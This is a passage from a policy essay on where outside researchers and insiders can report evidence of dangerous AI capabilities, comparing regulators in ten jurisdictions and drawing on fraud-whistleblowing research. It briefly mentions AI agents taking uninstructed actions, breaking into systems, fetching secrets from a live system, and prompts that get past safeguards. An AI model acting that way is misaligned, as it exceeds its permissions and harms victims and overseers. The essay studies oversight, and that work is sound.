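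Politicians responded within a day. Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu cited them as another reason to pass a bill on an AI "kill switch". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, though Sanders had already been working on legislation. New York's Attorney General invited reports from AI workers nine days after the resignation, but the timing may have been a coincidence. No regulator appears to have opened an investigation because of Coxon's posts.

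A few weeks later David Robinson left OpenAI and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped write the company's Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. The essay criticised OpenAI's policy of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, because this accepts that failures will happen. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Again, no authority appears to have announced any action. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes a White House document in which six companies, including OpenAI, promised to "self-police".

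Both resignations attracted far more attention than a complaint form could, but Coxon and Robinson mainly offered their judgement of how the companies behave. A regulator could more easily investigate a specific claim, such as that a safety report had left out a particular test result, than a company's culture. Robinson was in a good position to know of any such omission.

Insiders have good legal reasons to speak only in general terms in public. Releasing a document might breach a confidentiality agreement of the kind that prompted the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, while giving an opinion reveals few secrets. Whistleblower laws in California, New York and the EU also give less protection to people who go to the press than to those who report to an authority. OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to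 grow artificial minds’*, though it is unclear whether their cases were related to safety concerns.

Someone who goes public can still make a confidential report. A former employee, for example, can write an essay about the general problem and send the specific evidence to an authority. It is usually safer to send the evidence first, before the company learns from the essay that the former employee is a critic and starts looking for the source of any leak.

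### Letters to legislators

Legislators can question the officials who enforce the law, though they cannot order changes to a model. At California's hearing in August, they got the Office of Emergency Services to explain in public why it had not required a report of the Hugging Face breach. A member of the European Parliament can send the Commission a written question, which Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires it to answer. A sympathetic member could ask where an outside researcher should send evidence about a model. The Parliament publishes the question and the answer, so neither should contain dangerous information.

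EU citizens and residents can also petition the Parliament under Article 227 if the matter falls within the EU's responsibilities and affects them directly. The second condition may be hard to meet for a risk that threatens everyone equally.

Legislators' offices vary in how well they keep secrets, so a sender should not assume a letter will stay confidential. Employees' legal protection for such a letter is clearest in New York, uncertain in California and subject to strict conditions in the EU. An independent researcher has no job at the developer to lose, and so can write freely, but should describe the danger without enclosing the prompts.

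Public pressure can also lead to new official routes. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter published a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website urging the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblowing channel with anonymous communication. The Commission launched one four months later, although the statement may not have been the reason.

### Public incident databases

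The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from journalists, researchers and users, and its editors review each one before adding it. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies in their study. Most of the public incidents concerned harmful content, while companies' disclosure policies focused on technical security. A database may therefore accept evidence that a bug bounty would reject.

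Incident databases are particularly useful to people whose evidence is weak on its own, such as a user with a single transcript, because they can group similar cases involving the same model. Developers who sign the code of practice also agree to check these databases for signs of serious incidents, so an entry may reach a company that ignored the original complaint.

The database accepts anonymous submissions, but it can't protect anyone from retaliation. An insider who submits company information for publication is making a public disclosure under EU law. No regulator has a duty to read the entries. The pathogen researcher could submit the finding as a hazard, without the prompts, but should not expect this to replace a report to an authority.

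### Support groups for insiders

Support groups help insiders decide whether to report, choose a recipient and protect themselves, but they can't open a case against a developer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has offered a service called Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. This could help an engineer who has seen an alarming result but doesn't know whether it is unusual. Other groups find lawyers for whistleblowers, or show them how to communicate securely and remove identifying data from files.

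Confidentiality depends partly on who gives the advice. Courts in most legal systems normally cannot force a lawyer to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. Conversations with other staff at a support group usually lack this protection. An insider should therefore ask to speak to a lawyer before naming the company or describing any documents.

In the EU, an employee who hands over the documents themselves before reporting to an authority also risks losing protection, because this counts as going public. The Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available to potential whistleblowers, and an employee can usually get that advice by describing the problem in general terms. The Directive also protects people who help someone report "in a work-related context", which covers a colleague who helps write the report but may not cover a volunteer at a support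 group.

Most support groups exist to help insiders. An independent researcher who fears a lawsuit or an account ban may get more help from their university's lawyers, ideally before testing starts, while the researcher can still change the method or ask the developer for permission.

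## How published routes compare across countries

Companies sell the leading models in many countries, so a researcher whose evidence does not fit the EU's forms could try another government. Many authorities offer only a general contact address, with no procedure that tells people what to include, who will read it and what happens next. The kind of body that receives the evidence also matters, because an institute that tests models may be able to confirm a danger, but only an authority with legal powers can order a developer to deal with it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) treats having an agency with the power to act as at least as important as protecting the people who report.

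The table applies the six questions from the start to the main routes in ten jurisdictions. A dash means there is no confirmed answer. The entries for South Korea, China, Japan, Canada and Singapore describe legal rules, mostly as they stood at the start of 2026. The authorities there may since have published their own reporting forms.

| Route | Who may file | About what | Anonymous? | Reply owed? | Protection for the sender | Outcomes published? |
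|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general complaints tool | Anyone | AI systems the AI Office supervises | No | Reference number, and notice if outside the remit | Confidentiality | Decisions in product cases |
| EU: downstream providers' channel | Downstream providers | Breaches of the model rules | No | The same, plus a hearing before proceedings close without a penalty | Confidentiality, limited by the developer's access to the file | No duty |
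| EU: AI Act Whistleblower Tool | Insiders | Breaches and some other dangers | Yes | Feedback in 3 to 6 months, promised voluntarily | Ban on retaliation, if EU law governs the job and the report concerns a breach | No figures found (December 2026) |
| EU: scientific panel alerts | Panel members; for outsiders, nothing found (24 November 2026) | Risks from models, with or without a breach | – | None to outsiders | – | No duty |
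| California: Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | – | No | Exemption from public records law | Annual summary from 2027 |
| California: Attorney General | Covered employees | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | – | No | Ban on retaliation | Annual summary from 2027 |
| New York: Attorney General | AI workers | Unsafe or illegal practices | Yes | – | Ban on retaliation, normally after telling a supervisor | – |
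| US federal: voluntary reports | Organisations that train, evaluate or deploy AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | – | – | – | – |
| UK: prescribed persons | Workers | Each body's own subjects; on frontier AI, nothing found (list of 26 November 2025) | Yes | No | Ban on retaliation | Annual figures |
| UK: AI Security Institute | General contact only | Feedback and inquiries | – | – | – | – |
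| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | No conditions in the AI Basic Act | Labelling, safety of the largest models, high-impact AI | Not for a petition | Yes, for a petition | None in the AI Basic Act | – |
| China: internet regulators | Users of the service | Generative AI services that break the rules | – | From the provider | Confidentiality for reports about network security | Totals for reports about online content |
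| Japan: the responsible ministry | Workers | Offences under listed laws | – | Duty to investigate | Ban on retaliation | – |
| Canada: Privacy Commissioner | Individuals | Misuse of personal information | Confidentiality on request | Report, normally within a year | Ban on retaliation against employees | Selected findings |
| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Commission | Individuals | Misuse of personal data | – | No duty to investigate | – | Enforcement decisions |

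### The United Kingdom's list of prescribed persons

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Britain who make certain disclosures in the public interest, including about a danger to anybody's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who learned that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen could report this under the Act even if the company had followed every rule that applied to it. The EU Directive would require the engineer to have a reasonable belief that there had been a breach.

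An engineer can always tell their employer, but finding somebody outside the company to report to is harder. The safest outside recipient is usually a prescribed person, a body or official that the government has named in an order to receive disclosures about particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that recipient's subjects, so a worker who chooses the wrong one can lose their protection.

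The government's guidance page *Whistleblowing* sets out the list. In the version of 26 November 2025, no entry mentions artificial intelligence, and the AI Security Institute is not on it. Several of the listed bodies could take evidence about some part of an AI company's business:

- Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act, which may include some chatbots.
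- The Information Commissioner covers data protection.
- The Competition and Markets Authority covers services that harm consumers' interests.
- The Secretary of State for Business and Trade covers fraud and other misconduct in relation to companies.
- The Health and Safety Executive and local authorities cover dangers to the public "arising out of or in connection with the activities of persons at work".

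The last entry comes closest to covering the pathogen evidence, because people train and release models at work and the danger is to the public. But the Executive covers only the workplaces it inspects, and in Britain local councils inspect most offices. The engineer's prescribed person may therefore be the local council, whose inspectors normally deal with shops, offices and warehouses and cannot test a model. A tribunal might also decide that the entry was not meant to cover harm that a stranger does months later with a product's help.

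Workers may also go to a member of parliament, but an MP is a prescribed person only for subjects that the order already assigns to another body, so this doesn't fill the gap.

If no listed body fits, the law can still protect the engineer for telling someone else, under stricter conditions. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. The engineer must also normally have told the employer already, or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for failures of an "exceptionally serious nature". Courts and tribunals decide what that means, but an AI model that helps with a biological weapon would be a strong candidate. A protected report to the AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office would probably have to rely on these rules, so the engineer would have to predict whether a tribunal would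 find the report reasonable.

In other respects the British protection is fairly strong. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a protected disclosure. Dismissed employees can ask a tribunal to keep their contract in force until the full hearing, but they must apply within seven days of dismissal. Prescribed persons must generally publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, but the Act does not require them to investigate a disclosure or reply to the person who made it.

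The Act protects only workers, so none of this helps an outside researcher. A researcher can write to Ofcom or the Information Commissioner as a member of the public, but without whistleblower protection.

### What the AI Security Institute can do with evidence

The AI Security Institute is the British body best able to judge the pathogen evidence. Its website describes it as a research organisation within government, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how well their safeguards prevent misuse. The same description gives no way for outsiders to submit evidence about a model. Its *Privacy Policy*, dated November 2024, covers people who contact it with feedback or inquiries. This suggests a letter would reach someone, but a researcher can't tell from the policy whether anyone would test the claim.

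A researcher could make a test more likely by using Inspect, the Institute's publicly released evaluation software, because staff could then rerun the experiment without rebuilding it. The Institute also awards grants and works with outside research teams, so a researcher who already knows someone there has a better chance of being heard, much as with the EU's scientific panel.

If the test confirmed the danger, the AI Security Institute could tell ministers and the developer, but it could not order the developer to change the model. It is part of the Cabinet Office, according to the government page *AI Security Institute*, and depends on companies' cooperation. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI policy, found the AI Security Institute's work disconnected from regulatory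 action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can demand access to models and set conditions for their release.

British officials have encouraged researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards to report it to the companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed the bug bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched.

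### New powers before Parliament

Britain may soon have an authority with powers over developers. In October 2026 the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that a model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or a data centre relies on the model. Smith complains that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause.

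It is unclear what would trigger these powers. Miller notes in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, that the clause lets the government gather information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. Miller, whose own company found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from a live system, objects that companies would report near misses like that voluntarily, if at all. The same would apply to the pathogen finding, since it involves no loss of control.

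The government may still widen the reporting rules. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will look at how serious AI incidents and near misses "can be identified and reported", and will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

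*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for broader legislation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the report recommends a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause dangerous training and block releases. Former employees told the MPs that contracts and financial incentives discourage staff from speaking up. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. The list does not include the lack of a way for outside researchers to submit evidence, although the proposed regulator would be an obvious place to send it.

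### Federal contact points in the United States

The main federal contact point for AI safety is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary government contact for testing and joint research. Like its British counterpart, CAISSI can study a model but cannot order changes to it.

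The closest thing to a US federal submission procedure is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guidance that introduced the term "control incident". It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company first makes any reports the law requires, for example to law enforcement, and can then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and a security centre at the National Security Agency. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it broke into.

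The guidance treats victims mainly as people the developer should contact. It says developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Developers should also set up channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents to them. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is a little harsh, because a hacked company that received an agent's full transcript would know much more than Hugging Face did on the day of its breach. But victims still depend on the developer to notice the problem and admit to it. They can report the attack as a cybercrime, but the guidance is not written to help them explain to CAISSI what went wrong with the model.

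The definition of a control incident also excludes most evidence of dangerous capabilities. An agent's action counts only if it is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A model that explains how to make a pathogen when asked is following an instruction, so its answer does not count. If a researcher got that answer with a clever prompt, it would show a failure of the safeguards. Such a failure may be just as dangerous, but CAISSI and the NSA have not asked to hear about it.

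NIST also publishes contact addresses that a researcher could mistake for a way to submit evidence. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gives an email address for questions and comments. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which uses the centre's former name, is for experts who want a job, a guest research post or a collaboration. A researcher could use either contact to ask where to send a finding.

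MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study what reporting AI incidents requires, and is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The pathogen evidence would fit best under misuse. It is unclear whether CAISI could handle many reports. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. The article also reported that its staff answer to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Someone with evidence that would embarrass a company close to the administration might reasonably prefer to send it to a state official.

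### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer than any of the other laws to giving outsiders a way to report a dangerous model. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and added conditions about how advanced and risky the AI system is.

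Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate suspected breaches of this duty, of the rules on labelling AI output and of the duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring. A report or civil petition about a breach is one ground for an investigation, and the article does not limit who may submit them. An academic could therefore allege that a developer had failed to manage the risks of its largest model, a type of complaint that the EU's general complaints tool excludes.

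The ministry can demand documents, send in officials and order the company to stop or correct a breach. It may decide not to investigate, but South Korea's general law on civil petitions requires it to tell petitioners the result. Petitioners have to identify themselves, and the AI Basic Act gives them no protection against a lawsuit or an account ban. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects users or the market in South Korea, and large foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative.

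In practice the route is weaker than the law's text suggests. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a frontier developer. The government also announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only exceptional cases during that period, such as those involving deaths. Companies had objected that a complaint alone could trigger an investigation. The ministry opened a support desk when the law took effect, but it is meant to answer companies' questions about compliance.

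### Complaints about AI services in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up an easy way for the public to complain, publish their procedure and time limits for handling complaints, and tell complainants the result. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities if they find that a service breaks the rules, but sets no deadline for an answer.

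In China, a complaint to the company can also lead to a report to the government. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example through further training, and inform the authorities. Western developers generally have no such duty when an outsider reports a flaw. However, Chinese officials receive the developer's account instead of the researcher's evidence.

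A rule about outputs suits outside researchers, who can show that a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon without having to prove that the developer neglected a risk assessment. But China's rules were written largely to control speech. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, runs a website and a telephone line, 12377, for reports of "illegal and harmful" information online. That phrase covers political content, and evidence about loss of control would fit poorly there.

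A separate provision in China's Cybersecurity Law lets any person or organisation report conduct that endangers network security. The authority that receives the report must keep the reporter's details confidential, protect their lawful rights and pass the report on if another department is responsible. A company that traced a break-in to a Chinese developer's AI agent might use this provision, though a foreign company may doubt how much protection it would receive in practice.

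### Japan, Canada and Singapore

Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance or advice, but it has no penalties. Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers only reports of offences and other breaches that carry penalties under listed laws, so it would not cover a report that someone had ignored the AI law alone. Amendments that took effect on 1 December 2026 strengthened the Act's protection and extended it to freelancers, which could help a contracted tester who discovers a breach of some other law. The ministry responsible for the broken law has to investigate a valid report. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has published a guide to responding to AI incidents, but it is meant for policymakers and for security teams and managers at organisations that use AI.

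Canada's broad AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The established route for complaints about AI companies is the Privacy Commissioner, who must normally investigate an individual's complaint about the misuse of personal information and report within a year. Under the law at the start of 2026, the Commissioner could recommend changes but not order them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, does research and has no enforcement powers.

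Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission can order companies to change how they handle personal data, and it publishes its decisions. The government's voluntary 2024 framework for generative AI recommends that developers set up ways to receive and report incidents. In both countries, the privacy regulator is the clear place to report that a chatbot revealed someone's medical records, but not that it helps people make pathogens.

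### A researcher in Brazil

Suppose the researcher with the pathogen evidence works at a Brazilian university, has no connection with the developer, and tested a model sold worldwide.

The EU is an obvious place to start because, according to METR's guide to frontier AI rules, the AI Act's safety requirements generally apply to developers of the largest models deployed there. A complainant doesn't have to live in the EU. But the general tool excludes the allegation and the other two channels exclude the researcher, so the researcher can only send a signed letter. Portuguese is a treaty language, so the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles the researcher to an answer in Portuguese, but not to a test of the model. If no answer came, the researcher could not complain to the European Ombudsman, although a resident of Lisbon could.

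In the United States, California's portal accepts reports from the public, and SB 53 does not require the sender to be in California. But no critical safety incident has occurred for the researcher to report. New York's portal is for AI workers, and the federal guidance deals with uninstructed actions. The researcher could write to all three under their own name, but none would have to reply.

In Britain, an outside researcher does not count as a worker who can make a protected disclosure. The researcher could write to the AI Security Institute, whose staff can repeat the experiment and may already have special access to the model. The institute would not have to reply, and it could only ask the developer to act.

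South Korea's law fits the subject best, if the model is above the threshold and has users there. The researcher would file a petition under their own name, alleging a breach of Article 32, and the ministry would have to report the result. But the evidence does not show whether the developer assessed the risk, so the researcher would have to ask the ministry to find out. During the grace period, the ministry would probably decline unless somebody had already been harmed.

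If the developer offers the same service to the public in mainland China, Chinese rules would require it to deal with the complaint and, if it accepted that the output was illegal, inform the authorities. The researcher might not count as a user of the Chinese service, and so might have no right to complain directly to a regulator. The privacy regulators in Canada and Singapore would have no reason to open a case, and Japan's whistleblower law would not cover the researcher.

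The researcher can therefore expect at most two official answers, from Brussels and Seoul, and neither has to include an assessment of the danger. The most promising approach is probably to write to both the AI Office, which has the power to evaluate the model, and the AI Security Institute, which has the staff to confirm the result. Each letter should mention the other and leave out the prompts.

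### Who gets in, and who gets an answer

Access to most of these routes depends on a person's relationship with the developer. Employees, and in some places contractors, have the widest choice. Members of the public can complain about products, personal data or harm that has already happened. Except in South Korea, an outsider with evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities has almost nowhere to file it. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that such evidence comes from developers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* includes the California legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers" is necessary, and the EU's and the US federal government's incident rules are based on the same idea.

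A danger that breaks no rule is even harder to report. California, New York and the UK protect people who disclose one, but only if they work for the company or have a similar connection with it, and California's conditions are very narrow. Outsiders are left out partly because these are employment laws, meant to prevent dismissals. But in passing them, legislators accepted that a danger alone is worth reporting, and an academic's evidence of the same danger may be as good as an insider's.

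Only the insider portals in the EU and New York promise anonymity, while the public routes in the EU and South Korea require a name. Requiring a name is reasonable when officials need to judge a stranger's competence, but it exposes outsiders to the developer without any of the safeguards an employee has.

The right to a reply rarely comes from AI law. The Brazilian researcher would be entitled to one reply under the EU's Charter and another under South Korea's general law on petitions, and the Canadian Commissioner's duty to report comes from privacy law. These laws were designed for people with a grievance of their own, so they require the authority to answer the sender but not to act on the risk to everybody else. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an alert from the scientific panel obliges the AI Office to make a decision about the risk, but not to answer the person who supplied the evidence.

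## What is lost when no route is published

Few authorities have published a way for an outside researcher to submit evidence of what a model can do. The argument that they should has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Outsiders hold evidence that regulators would otherwise lack.
2. A published route makes that evidence more likely to arrive in a form officials can use.
3. Officials act on the evidence that arrives.
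4. The benefits exceed the cost of handling submissions.

Nobody appears to have tested this argument on AI. The routes are new, and the authorities that run them have published almost no figures. The evidence on financial fraud is better, because academics have counted who discovers it and regulators have taken tips from the public for years. In both fields, the company holds the records and may have reasons to hide them. But unlike someone committing fraud, an AI developer may not know about the danger that an outsider has found.

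### Who discovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous, such as cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

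In 64 of the cases, the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the fraud in most of the other 152 cases, and the closest counterpart to each in AI.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Developers' employees |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None |
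| Financial analysts | About 14% | Outside researchers |
| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% | Cybersecurity and data protection authorities |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Contracted testers |
| The SEC | 7% | The AI Office |

The SEC had legal powers and specialist staff but revealed only one fraud in 14. Most of the others who revealed frauds came across the evidence through their normal work. This supports the premise that a regulator needs outsiders, and it suggests that officials can't easily predict which outsiders will have the evidence.

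Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. A testing company that depends on developers for work may face similar pressure to keep quiet, so regulators have good reason to want evidence from people whom developers don't pay.

The study includes only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many stayed hidden or who might have revealed them. It also doesn't measure whether having somewhere to report made a difference. Journalists, for example, could publish what they found without reporting it to anyone.

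The AI incidents of 2026 partly fit the same pattern. GovAI credits outsiders with revealing some of them, and those outsiders had evidence that no regulator appears to have collected, such as the count of agents' edits to the German wiki. But other incidents became public through developers and government evaluators.

It is less clear how often outsiders have new evidence about dangerous capabilities. An outsider's finding adds something only if developers and government institutes missed the danger in their tests, or if officials never saw the results. Nobody outside the companies and institutes can say how often that happens.

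### Does a published route bring in better evidence?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, but 34% came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers.

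The survey also compared organisations with and without a formal way to report fraud, such as a web form or a telephone hotline. The typical fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 in organisations that had one, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those that did not.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the premise. Organisations that set up a hotline probably also have better accountants and stricter controls, which could explain much of the difference. The examiners chose which cases to submit, so the sample isn't random. The survey also covers reports made to the organisation that lost money to the fraud, whereas the pathogen researcher wants to report to a regulator that hasn't suffered a loss.

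Many people who report fraud don't use a formal channel and most often tell their direct supervisor instead. An outside researcher has no supervisor at the developer and may not know anyone at the regulator, so a published address could matter more to the researcher than to the employees in the survey.

The SEC's whistleblower programme is a closer comparison, because it sends evidence to a regulator and accepts it from outsiders. People can earn 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects if their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The information can come from their own analysis, so they don't need to have worked for the company. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the programme received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. One of them received about $2 million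 for a tip that prompted an investigation and alerted staff to a possible ongoing fraud.

These figures show that people will use a published route in large numbers and that some of what they send is valuable. The report doesn't give the number of tips that led to investigations, so the figures don't show how much is valuable. Dividing 48 awards by 27,000 tips would be misleading, since awards can come years after the tip, and useful information may not lead to a penalty large enough to qualify for an award.

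Money also explains some of the interest. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. They found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. None of the AI routes offers a reward, so fewer people may use them than the SEC's experience suggests.

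The SEC has become less generous with whistleblower awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that total awards in the 2025 fiscal year were the lowest since 2017, and that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the following quarter. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found in August that total payments had recovered slightly but the average award had never been smaller. If this discourages people from reporting, the number of tips should fall over the next few years.

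Academic researchers have different motives from the SEC's informants. They already publish without being paid for each finding, and many would probably spend an hour on a form if they thought someone would read it. For them, the main benefit of a published route may be learning what to send. Officials cannot repeat an experiment if the researcher forgot to record the model version, and a researcher writing without instructions has to guess that officials will need it. None of the fraud studies measures this benefit, but it doesn't depend on rewards or on many submissions.

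### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, stole billions of dollars through a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors receive later investors' money instead of real profits. The scheme lasted until Madoff confessed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston who did not work for Madoff, had been warning the SEC for eight years. According to The Washington Times (2009), he told Congress that he had needed only four hours to see through Madoff's figures.

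Markopolos sent the SEC versions of his analysis in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The last version listed about 30 warning signs. The inspector general, who investigates the SEC's own conduct, counted six substantive complaints about Madoff from various people between 1992 and 2008. The SEC conducted five examinations and investigations in that time, and none uncovered the fraud.

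In 2000 Markopolos explained his analysis in person at the SEC's Boston office. Talking Points Memo's *Madoff* quotes the inspector general's finding that a senior official there did not understand it. This was probably why the office did not investigate the complaint or pass it to the SEC region that covered New York, where Madoff worked.

The 2005 complaint led to an investigation, but a lawyer who had joined the SEC only 19 months earlier did most of the work. The team mostly examined whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser and whether his fund's investors had received adequate information. According to Posner's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, a team on another examination looked for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) because that was the subject its members knew.

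SEC examiners could have exposed Madoff's scheme with one phone call to the clearing agency that supposedly handled his trades. Madoff gave them his account number there and expected them to check it. "I thought it was the end game, over," he later told the inspector general. The SEC never followed up with the agency. Two SEC teams once examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until he mentioned it.

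The inspector general found no evidence that corruption or a personal connection had influenced the work. According to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government reference service on criminal justice, the inspector general concluded that the SEC had more than enough information to uncover the fraud at any time from June 1992 if it had followed up properly. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, blamed a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite". A lack of expertise may therefore not have been the only problem, and officials who understand AI well could still be too impressed by a famous developer.

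The Madoff case seriously weakens the premise that officials act on the evidence they receive. Markopolos knew where to send his analysis, got a meeting and tried again when nothing happened. A competent reader would have helped him far more than a better form.

The AI Office is better placed than the SEC's Boston office was, because it can call on the scientific panel and outside evaluators. But it could repeat the mistake of the team that concentrated on registration. An official who can't judge a result about pathogens may instead check whether the developer has published a summary of its training data, because that rule is familiar and easy to apply.

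Researchers can reduce this risk by suggesting a quick test that would support or refute their claim. For many findings, officials could run a few prompts on a stated model version. This is harder for the pathogen evidence, because someone with biological expertise must decide whether the answers would help. An authority without such an expert should hire or borrow one before it invites the evidence.

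### Weak, dangerous and false submissions

Publishing a route would bring in bad submissions as well as good ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025, and over 14,000 the year before. The AI Office is small and might reasonably fear attracting someone that persistent.

As a rough estimate, suppose the Office received 1,000 submissions a year and an official spent ten minutes on each. That would take about 170 hours, or a little over a month of one person's time. If 20 deserved a week each of a specialist's attention, they would take up nearly half of the specialist's year. On these assumptions, checking the promising reports would take much more time than rejecting the bad ones, and officials would presumably want to check promising reports however they arrived.

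A structured form with required fields, such as the model version and success rate, would make rejections faster. Officials could group duplicates by model and type of failure and record how many there are, because ten independent reports of the same failure are better evidence than one. Reports from a persistent sender could go into a single file. But strict requirements would exclude some senders with real evidence, such as a small company that has been hacked and doesn't know which model was responsible. They would need a different form, or a person to call.

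Some submissions would contain information that could help a terrorist, such as working prompts for making pathogens. A collection of these prompts would attract hackers, and an ordinary email inbox is a bad place to keep it. The authority could ask for a summary first and request the prompts only if officials needed them. The prompts should be uploaded in encrypted form, and only a few people should be able to open them, on computers with no internet connection. These precautions would also protect officials from malicious attachments.

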